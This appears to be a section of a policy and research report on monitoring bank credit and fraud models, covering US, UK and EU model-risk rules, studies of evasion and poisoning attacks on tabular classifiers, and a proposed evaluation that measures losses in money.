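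Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The engineers worked on products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars, and some worked in finance. Several of their practices resembled reliability engineering, including on-call rotations, performance targets for models, and older or simpler models kept as fallbacks. Engineers also complained of so many false alerts about data quality that staff began to ignore them. Eighteen interviews can show that these practices and problems exist, but not how common they are in banks.

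The review by Naveed and colleagues covered 100 academic publications and 36 from outside academia, such as company blogs. It found far more work on drift and model performance than on fairness and other aspects of responsible use, for which the tools were also less mature. Researchers often overlooked practitioners' difficulties. Teams had few monitoring tools they could automate and adapt to their own needs.

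There is less first-hand evidence from banks. The accounts of BGL BNP Paribas and nuFormer do not show how many alerts staff receive or how quickly they respond. Preparation for failures looks weak, since few banks at the European Central Bank's workshops had explicit fallback procedures.

### US guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their model risk guidance from 2011, with SR 26-2. The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

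SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, given possible changes in products, clients, data or market conditions. How often a bank does this depends on the model and its importance. The list of changes does not include criminals adapting to the model, and the guidance never mentions attacks or data poisoning. A bank could follow the guidance in full without testing whether a fraudster can evade its model.

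The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models, including most of the credit and fraud models in use. It excludes generative AI, agentic AI (which can take actions by itself) and deterministic rules. Excluding rules leaves a gap in fraud systems, because a badly written rule can block as many customers as a badly trained model.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance also drops the old guidance's detailed discussions of topics including early-warning metrics, code checks and analysis of cases where staff override the model. All three are useful in monitoring, and a code check, for example,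 might have caught an error like Equifax's.

The regulators also raised the asset size above which the guidance is most relevant, from $1 billion to $30 billion. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In September they proposed new guidance on suppliers, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

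Examiners are still paying more attention to AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

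In November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The framework covers uses including credit decisions and fraud detection, but according to a footnote (OCC, 2026), it applies more to generative and agentic systems. For other models, the principles of SR 26-2 apply.

The OCC framework fits a fraud team's needs better than SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists data and model integrity among the framework's security topics. The framework also covers fallback processes and the monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But it creates no new expectations for banks, so it mainly affects what examiners may ask.

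### The UK's SS1/23

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk when a model performs poorly.

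SS1/23 is more specific than SR 26-2 about accountability: it requires a named senior manager to take responsibility for the bank's overall approach to model risk. Banks should also consider applying similar controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if they do not count as models. A large set of fraud rules could qualify.

Like SR 26-2, SS1/23 sets out what supervisors expect and does not have the force of law. It also has no detailed programme for dealing with poisoned data or evasion. A bank that wants to cover these has to add checks for them to its own validation and monitoring.

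### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Annex III classifies AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The category covers only individuals, so it also excludes AI that scores companies for business loans.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples (the crafted inputs used in evasion attacks). The Act does not set a numerical test, so a lender has to decide how much protection is enough. Breaching the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

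A bank's credit model will therefore have to meet a legal duty to address poisoning and evasion, but its fraud model is exempt, even though criminals attack it far more directly. The fraud model is still subject to other EU laws, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the security of financial firms' computer systems.

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses that now have until 2 December 2027. The regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

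The Act also requires monitoring after a system goes into use, which it calls post-market monitoring. Under Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), a provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is normally the provider. The bank can make this part of the monitoring that financial law already requires.

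The starting date for this duty is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 72 is in a later chapter, so read literally, the duty may already apply. It would have little effect so far, because it exists to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that start in December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If it publishes then, lenders will have three months to adapt their plans.

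Banks will also have to reconcile the Act with existing financial rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that in November 2025 the European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the two. But the authority noted that the Act offers no relief from overlapping duties on human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity.

### Flexible guidance or binding rules

The best argument for flexible guidance is that nobody can write one set of thresholds that suits every model. If a law had required lenders to rebuild a model whenever PSI exceeded 0.25, the developers of CredWise would have had to rebuild one that ranked borrowers as well as before. Detailed guidance can have a similar effect even when it isn't binding. Orrick reports that banks and regulators applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks, and that this led to heavy spending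 on documentation and fixed validation cycles. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools they can use without new rules. The EU's delay also shows how hard it is to enforce detailed requirements before the technical standards exist.

The case for binding rules is strongest where a bank's errors mainly hurt other people. When a model rejects a creditworthy applicant, the applicant loses a loan, while the lender loses only some interest income and never learns of the mistake. The lender therefore has little reason to pay for monitoring that would reveal it. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch made a related objection to the EU proposals in bb.lv's *Expert* (2025), warning that biased models could deny people credit.

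Some US politicians want stricter supervision too. Bank regulators have left agentic AI out of their guidance, but *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* says the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called for scrapping recent limits on when supervisors can criticise banks. These demands are mostly about newer AI systems and cyber risks, so they are only indirectly relevant to ordinary credit and fraud models.

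A rule could require every important model to have a named owner, a fallback that staff have tested, and a record of alerts and responses that supervisors can inspect, while letting each bank choose its own indicators and limits. This would address the missing fallback procedures that the European Central Bank found, at a modest cost to banks that already have such procedures. It would help less against attacks, because a bank can keep complete records of its alerts and still have no indicator that a careful fraudster would trigger.

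## How robustness research differs from live monitoring

Robustness researchers test whether an attacker can make a model give the wrong answer. A fraud team needs to know how much money criminals can take before somebody notices, and how much it would cost to stop them. These questions can lead to different judgments of the same model. For example, Carminati and colleagues' random forest missed most individual thefts by an attacker with no inside knowledge, but it caught the attacks on most victims.

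### What 53 studies tested

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that introduced new evasion attacks on models for tabular data. Only five focused on finance. The review counts how many studies dealt with each practical question:

| What the study took into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack fools the model | 53 |
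| Whether the altered record is feasible in any respect | 44 |
| – values have a valid type and range | 38 |
| – features the attacker cannot change stay the same | 33 |
| – related features agree with each other | 28 |
| – all three of these constraints | 13 |
| Whether the attack works against a defence | 19 |
| How much computing time or how many attempts it needs | 18 |
| Whether it also fools a different model | 15 |
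| Whether the altered record looks realistic | 11 |
| How much money the bank loses | 1 |

The figure of 44 overstates how realistic the field is, since only 13 studies enforced all three kinds of constraint. Attacks that generate new records with a neural network are especially likely to break these constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 99% of the records these networks generated broke feasibility rules.

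The choice of data causes further problems. Twelve studies used only one data set, and some used data that no one would plausibly attack, such as measurements of iris flowers. Public fraud data often have anonymous features, as did the card data that Fok and colleagues attacked. A bank, however, knows what its features mean, so it can rule out impossible changes.

Researchers disagree about whether an altered record has to look realistic. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that it does not, because the attack succeeds whenever the model accepts a record that the attacker can produce. This argument is persuasive for card payments, since nobody looks at most approved payments, but less so for a loan application that a loan officer reads.

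The review also left out attacks that change the raw data before the system computes its features. That rule would exclude the attack by Carminati and colleagues, which used complete transfers, so there is probably more realistic work than the review counted.

### What the attacker knows

Of the 61 attacks in the review, 23 require full knowledge of the model and 32 require no inside knowledge. All seven attacks in the finance studies are in the second group. The attacker submits inputs and observes the model's responses, which is more realistic but can take hundreds of attempts.

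Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI how much access outsiders have to their systems. They then compared the answers with 11 research papers on evasion without inside knowledge:

| Attempts available to an outsider | Papers whose attack needs this many | Systems that allow this many |
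|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000, but limited | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% of participants did not answer. Few systems set their limit on attempts in the range that most of the papers use, although an attack that needs 1,000 attempts also works on the 24% of systems that allow more. Attacks that require full knowledge of the model were possible on only 4.1% of systems.

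Only 4.8% of the participants, or about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance, so these percentages are a poor guide to banks. They also don't account for the resources each attempt uses. If a bank blocks a stolen card after three suspicious payments, an attacker would need 167 cards to make 500 attempts.

Research on poisoning also tends to assume an attacker who can alter much of the training data. Grosse and colleagues cite a survey of 16 papers, mostly on images. In 13 of them, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In a training set of a million payments, 10% is 100,000 records, whereas the gang in the gift-card example needed only 200.

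About 72% of survey participants said outsiders had no access to their training data. A fraud team could honestly give that answer even though every customer's payments end up in its training set. The survey may therefore understate how exposed fraud models are to small, targeted poisoning attacks.

### Reversed predictions and stolen money

Most of the studies in the review measure success by the share of attempts that fool the model, which doesn't reflect how much money is stolen. An attack that gets 100 of 200 fraudulent payments approved at €5 each has a success rate of 50% and earns €500, while one that gets ten of 200 approved at €2,000 each has a success rate of 5% and earns €20,000. Only one study in the review, a 2020 paper on credit scoring by Ghamizi and colleagues, measured success by the bank's losses.

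Researchers rarely count the attacker's costs either. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics instead of the calculations common in research. (A gradient shows how a model's output responds to small changes in each input.) Apruzzese and colleagues checked 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's working time.

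The number of attempts an attack needs is a poor measure of how hard it is to carry out. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winning team was the last, so a criminal who is short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

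### Test sets and live payments

In a typical experiment, the model and the data stay fixed, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions of the same payment. On a live system, each attempt adds to the card's recent history, which can change the score of the next attempt.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that most attacks in the literature target static systems. An attacker on a live payment stream has to decide whether to act now, without knowing what will happen next, and cannot take the payment back. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for overlooking that modern models keep changing. The paper is about computer networks, but fraud models also change.

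Static tests also make the defender's job look easier than it is, because the researcher has every label at once. Adding realistic label delays can change which method looks best, as it did in the retraining study at BGL BNP Paribas.

### Models and the systems around them

A robustness test usually examines one model in isolation. By contrast, the 15 practitioners at European start-ups interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) often described whole pipelines with several uses of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 security papers and found that 78 covered only deep learning, although many banks use decision trees.

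Apruzzese and colleagues cite Facebook's spam detection as an example of a layered system. The first layers block attacks at scale, including repeated probing, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. An attacker struggles to learn which part of the system caught them because the final decision combines several layers and is not immediate.

Extra layers of checks help less if they all rely on the same signs. Suppose a crafted payment has a 70% chance of passing the rules, a 60% chance of passing the model and an 80% chance of passing later checks. If these chances are independent, it passes all three 34% of the time. But a payment designed to look ordinary may pass every layer for the same reason, which would bring its chance of passing all three closer to 60%.

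### Accuracy and analysts' time

A small drop in accuracy can create a lot of work. Suppose a defence raises the false positive rate from 0.7% to 0.8% at a bank with 100,000 payments a day. Accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the bank gets 100 more false alerts a day. If an investigator can check 50 cases a day, the bank needs two more investigators.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) includes analysts' time in an open-source simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix transfers are final, so banks try to stop fraud before the money moves. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through.

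With one fixed rule, 52% of alerts in the simulation expired before anyone dealt with them. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match the busiest times cut this to 2% without changing the model. A fixed rule outperformed one that accounted for queue length, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers halved the team.

An attacker could exploit such a queue by sending many small suspicious transfers to keep the analysts busy, then a large one that expires before anyone reviews it. A robustness test of the model alone would miss this, because the attack could succeed even if the model scored every transfer correctly.

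### A bank system with untested monitoring

Work that starts from a bank's operations can have the opposite gap. Staff at Royal Bank of Canada designed *ChequeMark* around the delay in clearing cheques. Business customers can withdraw money the day after depositing a cheque, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear and a foreign one up to 30. The developers tested the software's response times, its retries after a failure and its behaviour when data was missing. But the paper only suggests how to monitor the model, and the model's retraining process was not in use.

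One paper suggests retraining when the 30-day average PR-AUC falls by more than 5%. Its simulated data contain 438 fraudulent customers over 12 months, or about 37 a month. With so few, PR-AUC could easily fall by 5% by chance, and the paper does not test how often this would happen.

The evidence for the model's robustness is also thin. To simulate drift, the developers tested it on a group with more new customers than usual. The combined model had an F1 score of 83.8%, compared with 82.8% for XGBoost alone. The published rates imply that the combined model caught 80 of the 88 fraudulent customers and XGBoost caught 79. The customers in this test did not change their behaviour in response to the model, as real fraudsters might. According to the paper, the data are synthetic, and a fairer test would train on earlier cases and test on later ones.

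### What practitioners report

The early surveys are dated, but they show where the field started. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including two banks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The organisations most often named poisoning as the attack that most threatened their business. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing emails and malware.

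Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, about seven of them in finance or insurance. Twenty-four said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. That is 17% of the sample, but the descriptions give a different picture:

- Five described an attack on a machine-learning model: three cases of evasion and two of poisoning.
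- Six described data breaches.
- Four described other security problems, such as hackers using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave no details or were too vague to classify.

Even the five cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted they were deliberate. In the clearest case of poisoning, employees of a partner firm who feared that automation would replace them sabotaged the labels they were assigning. A bank that pays an outside firm to label cases could face the same problem.

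In a later survey, from 2023, Grosse and colleagues found no link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to their systems. Firms may therefore set access for commercial reasons without considering the risk of attack.

There is little newer evidence. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They found that professionals with a cybersecurity background worried more about attacks on models. None of these surveys can show how well banks protect their models today.

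### The public record of attacks

The number of documented attacks depends on how an attack is defined. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations. That search is about four years old and was not specific to finance. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against network security systems.

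Evasion certainly happens if it includes trial and error. One documented case on a live payment system is the user at Ant International who got through on the third attempt. The start-up interviews also produced evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. Overstated incomes also count as evasion, but a bank would normally record them as application fraud.

Poisoning is harder to document. The two cases in the 2022 survey are anonymous, and neither description mentions finance.

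Official fraud statistics cannot be used to count attacks on models if they leave out how the fraud worked. Brazil's central bank publishes monthly figures on disputed Pix payments, but Zeimarani and colleagues note that it does not break them down by type of fraud. These sources are too old, too small or too general to show how many attacks on financial models there have been, but they do not show that there have been none. Anyone who gives a precise annual rate of poisoning attacks should therefore explain how poisoned records were distinguished from ordinary labelling errors.

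### Why so few attacks are on record

One explanation is that criminals have easier methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. A fraudster who can talk a customer into sending money has even less need to study the bank's model.

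The other explanation is that firms do not notice or disclose attacks. Nine of the 24 incident reports in the 2022 survey contained no usable detail. The 2023 survey asked how easily participants could detect an attack, but the researchers discarded the answers because they clustered around the middle of the scale and gave too little information.

Sophisticated evasion is probably rare mainly because fraudsters have easier methods. Banks learn of many card frauds that get past a model when customers dispute the charges. Simple guessing is enough to explain many of these frauds, although the bank's records may not show whether the fraudster guessed what would get past the model or calculated it.

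The second explanation is more convincing for poisoning, because a chargeback shows that the bank approved a fraud but not whether poisoned training data caused the approval. For each large group of missed frauds, banks could look for declined attempts just before the first success, and for similar undisputed payments that entered the training data before the last retraining. Even anonymous counts of what they found would be better evidence than the surveys provide.

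### The case for worst-case tests

A worst-case test can find a weakness before criminals do, so researchers have good reason to study attackers that critics call unrealistic. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they studied were possible on some real systems. They also warned against relying for protection on settings that can change. A lender may be safe because outsiders can make only a few attempts, then lose that protection when it launches an online tool that gives instant decisions.

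If a strong attack fails, an attacker with less knowledge and less freedom should fail too. This holds only if the attack was well designed, unlike the one in FraudBench that discarded invalid records.

When a strong attack succeeds, the weakness it reveals may depend on changes that no applicant could make, and fixing it may cost more than it saves. Tests with unrealistic attacks can also rank models in the wrong order, as TabularBench found. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. A bank can therefore use worst-case tests to find weaknesses, but should use realistic tests to decide which are worth fixing.

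### AI agents and the cost of probing

AI agents could weaken the argument that sophisticated attacks are too expensive. In the phishing contest, the teams that placed first and third relied only on their own expertise. An agent with similar expertise could plan attempts, fill in forms and learn from the results at much lower cost.

How much an attacker saves by using an agent depends on their other costs. Suppose a gang needs 500 attempts to find a payment that a bank will approve, using 167 stolen cards at €15 each and 100 hours of work at €20 an hour. The total cost is about €4,500. If an agent does the work for €100, the total falls to about €2,600, most of it for cards.

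Suppose a lender has an online eligibility checker that accepts made-up details. The attacker needs no stolen cards, so the same agent cuts the cost from €2,000 to €100. The risk therefore rises most where attempts are free. The lender can reduce this risk by checking applicants' identities before showing them a decision, although this would put off some honest customers. The calculation does not show how many criminals use agents in this way.

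### An evaluation that operators could use

An evaluation that helps a bank decide what to do would need to include:

- Complete payments or applications in time order, with the bank's own system computing the features.
- An attacker with a fixed budget of money, cards and time, who sees only the final decisions. A separate test should cover an insider who knows the model.
- The rules, the model and the analysts together, with a realistic limit on how many cases the analysts can check.
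- Labels that arrive after realistic delays, and no labels for blocked payments.
- Ordinary drift and data faults as well as attacks, so that the test also measures false alarms.
- Results in terms of money lost, honest customers blocked, alerts per analyst and days until the team notices.

PixSim already has several of these elements. It records whether each simulated transfer is fraudulent, even if the bank blocks it, which avoids selective labels. In the simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.82 reduced the money lost by about a quarter compared with no intervention.

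Zeimarani and colleagues report that the simulator closely reproduced the share of disputed money that victims recovered in 2025, but not the figures for February to April 2026. They had to assume the mix of scams, and no public data show how much fraud such models prevent in practice. To test evasion, a simulator also needs fraudsters who choose each payment in response to the bank's earlier decisions.

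Stating results in money lets a bank work out whether a defence is worth having. Suppose a gang with 200 stolen cards takes €18,000 before the fraud team notices, and a defence reduces this to €7,000. The defence also blocks 40 more genuine payments a day. At €5 each, these cost €73,000 a year, so the defence pays for itself only if the bank faces at least seven such attacks a year.
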